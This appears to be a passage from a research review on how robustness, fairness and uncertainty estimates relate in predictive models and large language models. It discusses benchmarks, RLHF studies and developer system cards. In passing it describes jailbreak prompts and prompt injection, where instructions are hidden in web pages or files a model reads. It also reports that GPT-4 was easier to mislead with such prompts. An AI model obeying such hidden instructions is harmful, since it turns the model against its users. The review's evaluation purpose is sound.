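Women have larger sets than men in both clinics but smaller sets overall, because most women attend the clinic with easier cases. To equalise the overall averages, a hospital would have to enlarge women's sets or shrink men's, which would widen the gap in at least one clinic. Equal overall coverage can also hide large differences in coverage within clinics. Gao and colleagues propose adjusting the conformal scores in each category to narrow these differences while keeping the coverage guarantee for each group. They also prove a limit on how far any method can narrow them while keeping overall coverage equal.

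Equalizing coverage between groups for each outcome can rule out equal overall coverage, much as calibration can conflict with equal error rates. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes equal coverage between groups among people who have the same outcome. Suppose a readmission model's prediction sets cover 95% of patients who stay well and 55% of those who return, in both groups. If 10% of one group and 20% of the other return, overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55% = 91% in the first group and 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 55% = 87% in the second. Stricter fairness requirements can also make the sets less useful for everyone, since they make the sets larger on average, as *FedCF* (2025) notes.

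### Uncertainty as a measure of fairness

Comparing uncertainty between groups can reveal problems that error rates miss. Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, call a model fair in this sense if its average uncertainty is the same in every group. They use a Bayesian neural network to produce M slightly different predictions for each person. For a yes-or-no outcome with predicted probabilities p₁ to p_M and average p̄, the two kinds of uncertainty are

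epistemic = (1/M) Σ (pₘ − p̄)²

aleatoric = (1/M) Σ pₘ(1 − pₘ)

If ten models all give a patient a 50% risk, epistemic uncertainty is 0 and aleatoric uncertainty is 0.25. If five give 5% and five give 95%, epistemic uncertainty is about 0.20 and aleatoric uncertainty about 0.05. The average prediction is 50% both times, so a fairness measure based only on that average does not distinguish the two cases.

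Kuzucu and colleagues constructed artificial datasets on which a model passes the usual fairness measures but has unequal uncertainty across groups, and another on which it has equal uncertainty but fails those measures. So neither kind of fairness implies the other. Differences in uncertainty between groups can also suggest a remedy, because high epistemic uncertainty in one group points to a shortage of data about it, while high aleatoric uncertainty points to noisier records or missing information.

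Equal uncertainty is a less convincing requirement, because aleatoric uncertainty depends partly on base rates. If a model assigned every patient in Maryland their group's readmission rate, its aleatoric uncertainty would be 0.111 × 0.889 = 0.099 for White patients and 0.128 × 0.872 = 0.112 for Black patients. The difference would come entirely from the base rates and would not show that the model handled either group's records badly.

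Rosenblatt and Witter report more direct evidence that good uncertainty estimates can help with fairness. They ask that estimates be consistent (they hardly change when a developer alters a minor training setting) and calibrated (they match the actual variation in outcomes). For numerical predictions, their fairness measure compares the share of each group whose prediction falls below a given value. The disparity is the largest difference between the groups' shares at any value. The version that accounts for uncertainty replaces each prediction with a random draw from a bell curve whose centre and width the model supplies.

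On data about law students, the disparity was 0.965 for an ordinary model and 0.196 for one that also estimated its uncertainty, even though nothing was done to make that model fairer. Methods designed for fairness reduced it only to about 0.9. But the researchers scored the models without uncertainty estimates by the ordinary measure and the others by the new one, and switching to the new measure can lower the disparity even when no prediction changes. Suppose a model predicts a stay of five days for every patient in one group and four days for every patient in the other. The ordinary disparity is 1, the maximum. If each prediction also has a standard deviation of three days, the two bell curves overlap heavily and the disparity under the new measure is 0.13.

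If each bell curve correctly described what might happen to a student, draws from the curves would show the same disparity as the real outcomes, which was 0.484. The model's disparity was only 0.196, and it was also lower than the real one on the other four datasets. The curves evidently did not fit the outcomes closely, even though these models were far better calibrated than an ensemble. This is therefore weaker evidence that fairness and good uncertainty estimates help each other than the group DRO results on declining cases, where the worst-served people received more accurate predictions.

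### How certain a fairness result can be

Fairness measurements are uncertain because they come from a limited sample. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (Panero, Wit and Scutari, September 2026) examines what happens when a developer limits unfairness during training. The method splits each feature into a part that race, sex and age can predict and a part that they cannot. In the simplest case, unfairness is the share of the variation in predictions that comes from those attributes, and the developer caps it at r.

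To test how well the limit holds, they drew many random samples from the data and split each into a training and a validation part. They resampled the training part repeatedly, fitted a model with the required limit r each time, and measured its unfairness on the validation part. The measured values were spread around r, and some were above it. A developer who must stay below a legal limit should therefore train with a lower one. How much lower depends on the data. The spread was wider for the 5,855 defendants in the COMPAS data than for 20,800 law students. In COMPAS, some combinations of race and sex were very rare, the smallest having two people, and the models trained with limits of 0.2 and 0.5 were statistically indistinguishable.

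Fairness constraints can make conclusions look more certain than they are. A stronger constraint shrinks the estimated effect of race, but it may shrink the margin of error just as fast, so a developer cannot simply tighten the constraint until the effect is no longer statistically significant and then call the model fair. Panero and colleagues conclude that the constraint may reduce uncertainty about some of the model's parameters, but that choosing its strength adds another kind of uncertainty. Their resampling also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the original data, so a hospital would need further evidence to know how fair its model would be elsewhere.

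Uncertainty also affects fairness to individuals. Several models can be almost equally accurate and still disagree about the same person, whose loan or treatment then depends on which model an organisation happens to choose. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) cites a 2023 finding that group fairness requirements can increase this arbitrariness, and tests whether calibration reduces it. For each of nine credit datasets, an automated system trained up to 20 models, and Cavus kept those whose AUROC was within 5% of the best. Cavus then measured how often the other models' decisions differed from the best model's, before and after three standard calibration corrections.

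On five datasets where the models were poorly calibrated, the corrections generally reduced disagreement. On two small datasets where the models were already well calibrated, they increased both disagreement and calibration error. Those two datasets left only 200 to 264 cases for fitting the corrections, so the more flexible methods probably fitted noise. Ye and Li also found that too many rounds of multicalibration fit noise. A hospital with few patients in some group could therefore make its predictions for that group less reliable by trying to calibrate them.

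The benefits were also uneven. Platt scaling cut average disagreement from 6.2% to 2.1% among people with the more common outcome, and from 13.8% to 8.4% among people with the rarer outcome, such as default. The gap narrowed slightly, from 7.6 points to 6.3, but disagreement was about twice as common in the rarer-outcome group before scaling and four times as common after it. Cavus describes this as a burden on minorities, but the groups are defined by outcome, so the result does not show how calibration affects people of different races or sexes. All the models flagged anyone with a predicted risk above 50%, so when defaults are rare, calibrated models may agree more partly because they flag hardly anyone.

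Cavus warns that a lender could exploit these differences by trying several defensible calibration methods until it found one that rejects a particular applicant but barely changes the model's average performance. An auditor who checked only overall accuracy and calibration would find nothing wrong.

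## Whether the three properties go together in large language models

The models discussed so far each did one job, such as reading X-rays or scoring borrowers. A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. After further training, the same network can answer medical questions, write discharge letters and translate them. This range of tasks makes all three properties harder to define, and researchers have measured them in ways that are only partly comparable.

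### What changes when one model does many tasks

Distribution shift is hard to identify in a language model because outsiders often don't know what its training data contained. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, tested 30 models from 12 organisations and had very little information about how some of the models were built. A test question might be new to a model, or it might have appeared in the training data along with its answer. Shifts over time are the clearest case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on pre-release tests, gives June 2026 as the limit of the models' knowledge, so events after that date are a real shift from the training data.

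Researchers therefore often test robustness by altering the questions, for example by adding typing errors. Even the layout of a question can greatly change a model's score. HellaSwag is a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Meta's OPT model scored 79.1% on it when Liang and colleagues put each possible answer in a separate prompt. When they gave the model five worked examples and then listed the possible answers together, as in an exam, it scored 30.2%, barely better than guessing. A hospital's readmission model has no comparable weakness, because its inputs arrive in fixed fields.

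Fairness now covers text as well as decisions. If a hospital has a language model write discharge instructions, there is no yes-or-no outcome to which researchers can apply equalized odds. They instead check whether the text repeats stereotypes or insults people, and whether the model works less well for people who write in a particular dialect.

Analysts can also measure a language model's confidence in several ways. The network gives every possible next token a probability, so on a multiple-choice question they can use the probability of the letter "B". This works less well for free text, because the probability of one correct answer is split among many wordings. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask it the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree. These measures can differ widely. A model that gives "B" a probability of 60% may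 state a confidence of 95%, and it will answer "B" all ten times if it is set to always choose the most likely token.

Outside testers can't always see a model's token probabilities. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) explains that testers can see all of them when they run a model on their own computer, but companies that offer models over the internet vary in how many they release. A calibration test may therefore be possible for one model but not for another.

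### How joint benchmarks measure the three

Liang and colleagues' benchmark, HELM, measured all three properties on the same tasks. It covers accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency across 16 core tasks, and the researchers could measure 98 of the 112 combinations of metric and task. They tested robustness by altering each question with changes such as typing errors, and fairness with changes such as a switch of dialect. Both scores are the accuracy on the worst version of each question, so robustness and fairness share a formula and differ only in the list of alterations. Creager and colleagues similarly used one symbol for hospitals and demographic groups.

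Later benchmarks mostly kept robustness and fairness but dropped calibration. *DecodingTrust* (2023) examined OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives, and *TrustLLM* (2024) compared 16 models on six dimensions. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (2025) scored models that store some parameters with fewer bits to save memory, and *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) studied small models adapted to specialist fields.

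| | Robustness | Fairness | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Accuracy on the worst altered version, such as one with typing errors | Accuracy on the worst altered version, such as one in another dialect, and gaps between groups | Calibration |
| *DecodingTrust* | Attacks, unfamiliar inputs and misleading examples | Stereotypes and unequal predictions | Not among the eight perspectives |
| *TrustLLM* | Own dimension | Own dimension | Not among the six dimensions |
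| *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* | Attacks and unfamiliar inputs | Effect of sensitive attributes on predictions | Not among the four dimensions |
| *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* | Attacks that seek harmful help | Social bias in answers to questions | Share of true answers, under the name "factual calibration" |
| *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* | Repetition, shift and accidental changes | Unequal performance or harm | Expected calibration error, if probabilities are available |

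Some of these tests use familiar terms in different senses. The "factual calibration" test is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. Counting true answers measures accuracy rather than calibration. The robustness test in the same study measures how well a model resists attempts to get harmful help from it, which has little to do with whether a model still works at a new hospital.

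The mixed-precision study defines fairness as "the robustness of model predictions with respect to sensitive attributes", which makes fairness a kind of robustness. This definition works well when a model should ignore the attribute, such as race in a question about tax, but less well when groups need different answers, such as when a safe dose depends on age. The study also counts refusals as errors in most of its tests, so a model can score lower for declining to answer when unsure, which would elsewhere count as good selective prediction.

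The 2026 framework also covers all three properties, but it puts reported confidence under transparency, as Bhatt and colleagues argued for. This groups calibration with clear documentation and explanations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) covers models that write out intermediate steps before answering. It has separate chapters on robustness and fairness, and it discusses false statements in a chapter on truthfulness.

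### Whether better models improve on everything

Liang and colleagues found strong correlations between accuracy, robustness and fairness across their 30 models, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first on all three. Much of the correlation comes from how HELM scores the three properties, which makes it weaker evidence that they improve together than it appears. A model that cannot answer a question as written will seldom answer every altered version, so low accuracy nearly guarantees low robustness and fairness scores.

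Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly but loses a fifth of those correct answers when the questions contain typing errors, while another answers 40% correctly and loses only a twentieth. Their robustness scores are 64% and 38%, so the first model ranks higher even though typing errors reduce its accuracy far more. To find out whether robustness and fairness are linked independently of accuracy, a researcher would have to compare the share of its correct answers that each model keeps under each kind of change.

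There were also large exceptions. A 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA had the third-highest accuracy on questions about stories, at 72.6%, but scored only 38.9% after the robustness changes. On a test of recognising toxic comments, OPT was about equally accurate for comments that mentioned Black people (51.3%) and White people (50.8%). After the robustness changes, its accuracy fell to 8.8% and 24.3%, widening the gap from half a percentage point to more than 15. OPT was hardly better than chance even on the original text, so the changes mostly altered guesses, but a fairness check on that text alone would not have shown the wider gap.

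Where the data identified real groups, every model generally performed better for some than for others. OPT predicted the text of tweets best overall, but it needed 2.114 bits per byte for African American English and 1.506 for White English (fewer is better), a 40% difference.

Calibration was not consistently related to accuracy. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. More recently, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 leading models to state their confidence on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which could not be answered from the information given or from general knowledge. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy had worse Brier scores than random guessing with confidence set to the chance of being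 right.

It is easier to do worse than a guesser than it sounds. With four options, someone who picks at random and always reports 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of

0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.19

A model that is right 60% of the time but always reports 95% confidence scores

0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.36

The model answers far more questions correctly than the guesser, but someone who relied on its stated confidence would be badly misled about 40% of the answers.

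*DecodingTrust* gives another reason to doubt that more capable models are more trustworthy in every respect. It found that GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but easier to mislead with prompts written to get around its training, possibly because it followed instructions more precisely. *TrustLLM* found that more useful models tended to be more trustworthy overall. The two findings are compatible because an average over many tests can rise while resistance to one kind of attack falls.

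### What preference training does to a single model

Text-davinci-002 and a much smaller Anthropic model, both instruction-tuned (trained to do what users ask), did well across HELM's measures. Liang and colleagues took this as a sign that instruction tuning has broad benefits. But the models also differed in size, data and developer, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of tuning. Researchers would have to test the same model before and after tuning to do that.

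Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, did this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's choices between pairs of responses. They used four open models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters and about 100,000 choices based on general helpfulness and harmlessness. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, then trained the resulting model further in two separate ways. One rewarded the model according to a second network's prediction of what people prefer, and the other adjusted the model directly on the pairs.

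To measure bias, they presented 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 demographic groups and asked whether the model agreed. Agreement rose from less than 40% to more than 80%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%. The models improved on an ethics test, where the share of wrongful actions they failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with one method and 40.3% with the other. Most of the increase in bias and loss of truthfulness came from the first stage, in which the models only imitated preferred responses, rather than from the later stage, which used comparisons.

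A greater tendency to answer "yes" could explain why a model looks both more biased and more ethical. "Yes" is always the biased answer on the stereotype test and always the right answer on the ethics test, which asks whether an action goes against human morality and includes only wrong actions. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the bias result, since the training data favour agreement with users, but they interpret the ethics result as real progress. Adding some harmless actions to the ethics test would help to distinguish real progress from a tendency to say "yes".

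This study did not measure calibration or robustness, but others have. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a calibration error on a set of exam questions of 0.007 before post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, and 0.074 after it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar loss and largely corrected it with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the answers, so preference training had probably made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them.

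*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compared RLHF with training that only imitates good responses. RLHF was more robust to new kinds of input, and its advantage grew as the inputs differed more from the training data. It also made the responses less varied. This could make it harder to judge a model's confidence by whether its repeated answers agree, because a model that always gives the same answer looks certain even when it is wrong.

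Preference training has thus improved one kind of robustness, worsened the calibration of token probabilities and increased agreement with stereotypes. These results come from different models and comparisons, so they can't establish a trade-off among the three properties, but they are evidence against the idea that a standard way of improving language models improves all three together. The results are also old for this field. Li and colleagues expected the same trends in larger models, but recent results on bias, described below, give reason to doubt that.

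### Multicalibrated confidence for language models

Multicalibration, the strongest candidate for a shared condition, carries over to language models with one change, which is that the groups consist of prompts. Detommaso and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, used it to better estimate the chance that each answer is true. They formed groups by clustering similar prompts and by having the model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. They corrected existing confidence scores within these overlapping groups, which substantially improved the scores' calibration and accuracy.

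For example, a model's confidence might be right on average but too low for geography and too high for medicine, so a hospital that asks only medical questions would find it overconfident. Making a separate correction for each subject solves this, just as a separate correction for each group of patients did for the readmission model.

In this form the method links uncertainty with robustness to a change in the questions. It also addresses fairness only if the groups correspond to people. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024), Liu and Wu had language models write biographies and grouped the claims by attributes such as the subject's sex. Standard methods were reliable on average but not within particular groups, and methods that used the groups, including multicalibration, did better. These groups cover the people described in the text. Testing whether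 confidence scores are equally good for different users of a model would require data about the users.

The correction has two practical limits. First, it changes the score attached to an answer but not the answer itself, so a model that makes more mistakes about medicine, or about women, still makes them, although its scores reflect the risk more accurately. Second, it depends on a sample of answers that somebody has checked. When the developer replaces the model, the relation between score and truth may change, which amounts to concept shift. A correction fitted to Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 would have needed a new check by 9 November, the date of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

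### What developers report

Leading developers publish system cards with their new models, and these cover the three properties separately, if at all. Anthropic's September card reports demographic bias in a chapter on harmlessness, resistance to attack in a chapter on agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), and factual errors in a chapter on alignment. It has no section on calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same month, has one chapter on robustness and another on hallucinations (false statements). Its table of contents lists no heading in the first nine chapters that mentions demographic bias, fairness or calibration.

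Later system cards are divided similarly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, separates robustness from hallucinations. The November card for Claude Fable 5.2 has separate chapters for harmlessness and for attacks on agents, according to Mowshowitz's outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

In OpenAI's robustness chapter, "robustness" means resistance to people with bad intentions. It covers jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to obtain forbidden help, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker, and reports that the rate of successful defence against hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Resistance to these attacks is important for a model that handles someone's email, but it doesn't indicate how much accuracy the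 model will lose on a hospital's own patient records.

The bias test in Anthropic's card does connect fairness with uncertainty estimation. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) describes, for example, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. In half of the test, the text doesn't reveal the answer, so the correct response is "unknown". A model that detects when information is missing therefore also avoids the stereotype. Claude Mythos 5.1 answered 100% of these ambiguous questions correctly, with a bias score of 0.03%, where zero means that errors lean neither towards the stereotype nor against it.

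In the other half of the test, the text contains the answer. Mythos 5.1 got 89.9% of these questions right, with a bias score of −0.91%. Anthropic attributes this score to a slight tendency to answer "cannot be determined" more often when the right answer would confirm a stereotype than when it would contradict one. This uneven caution is a mild version of what Jones and colleagues found in classifiers, where declining to answer helped some groups more than others.

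These results also show that high accuracy on BBQ no longer has to come with stereotyped guesses. In 2022, the three most accurate models on HELM's version of the test were the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned towards social stereotypes. In the 2026 card, none of the four Claude models has a bias score above 0.55% on such questions. The two versions use different prompts and scoring, so only the broad contrast is informative.

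From Mythos 5 to its successor, Mythos 5.1, accuracy on the BBQ questions that contain the answer rose from 84.1% to 89.9%, and the bias score moved closer to zero. Mythos 5.1 was also Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside test of prompt injection. But without internet access, it declined to answer fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, correct answers minus incorrect ones, was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

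Declining less often is not necessarily a fault, because a model that can answer more questions correctly should decline fewer. The net score doesn't show whether it is a fault either, since a model with 60 right answers, 3 wrong ones and 37 refusals scores the same as one with 75 right, 18 wrong and 7 refusals, and a doctor might strongly prefer the first. Anthropic also changed many things between the two versions, so the comparison does not show that reducing bias or resisting attacks made the model more likely to answer.
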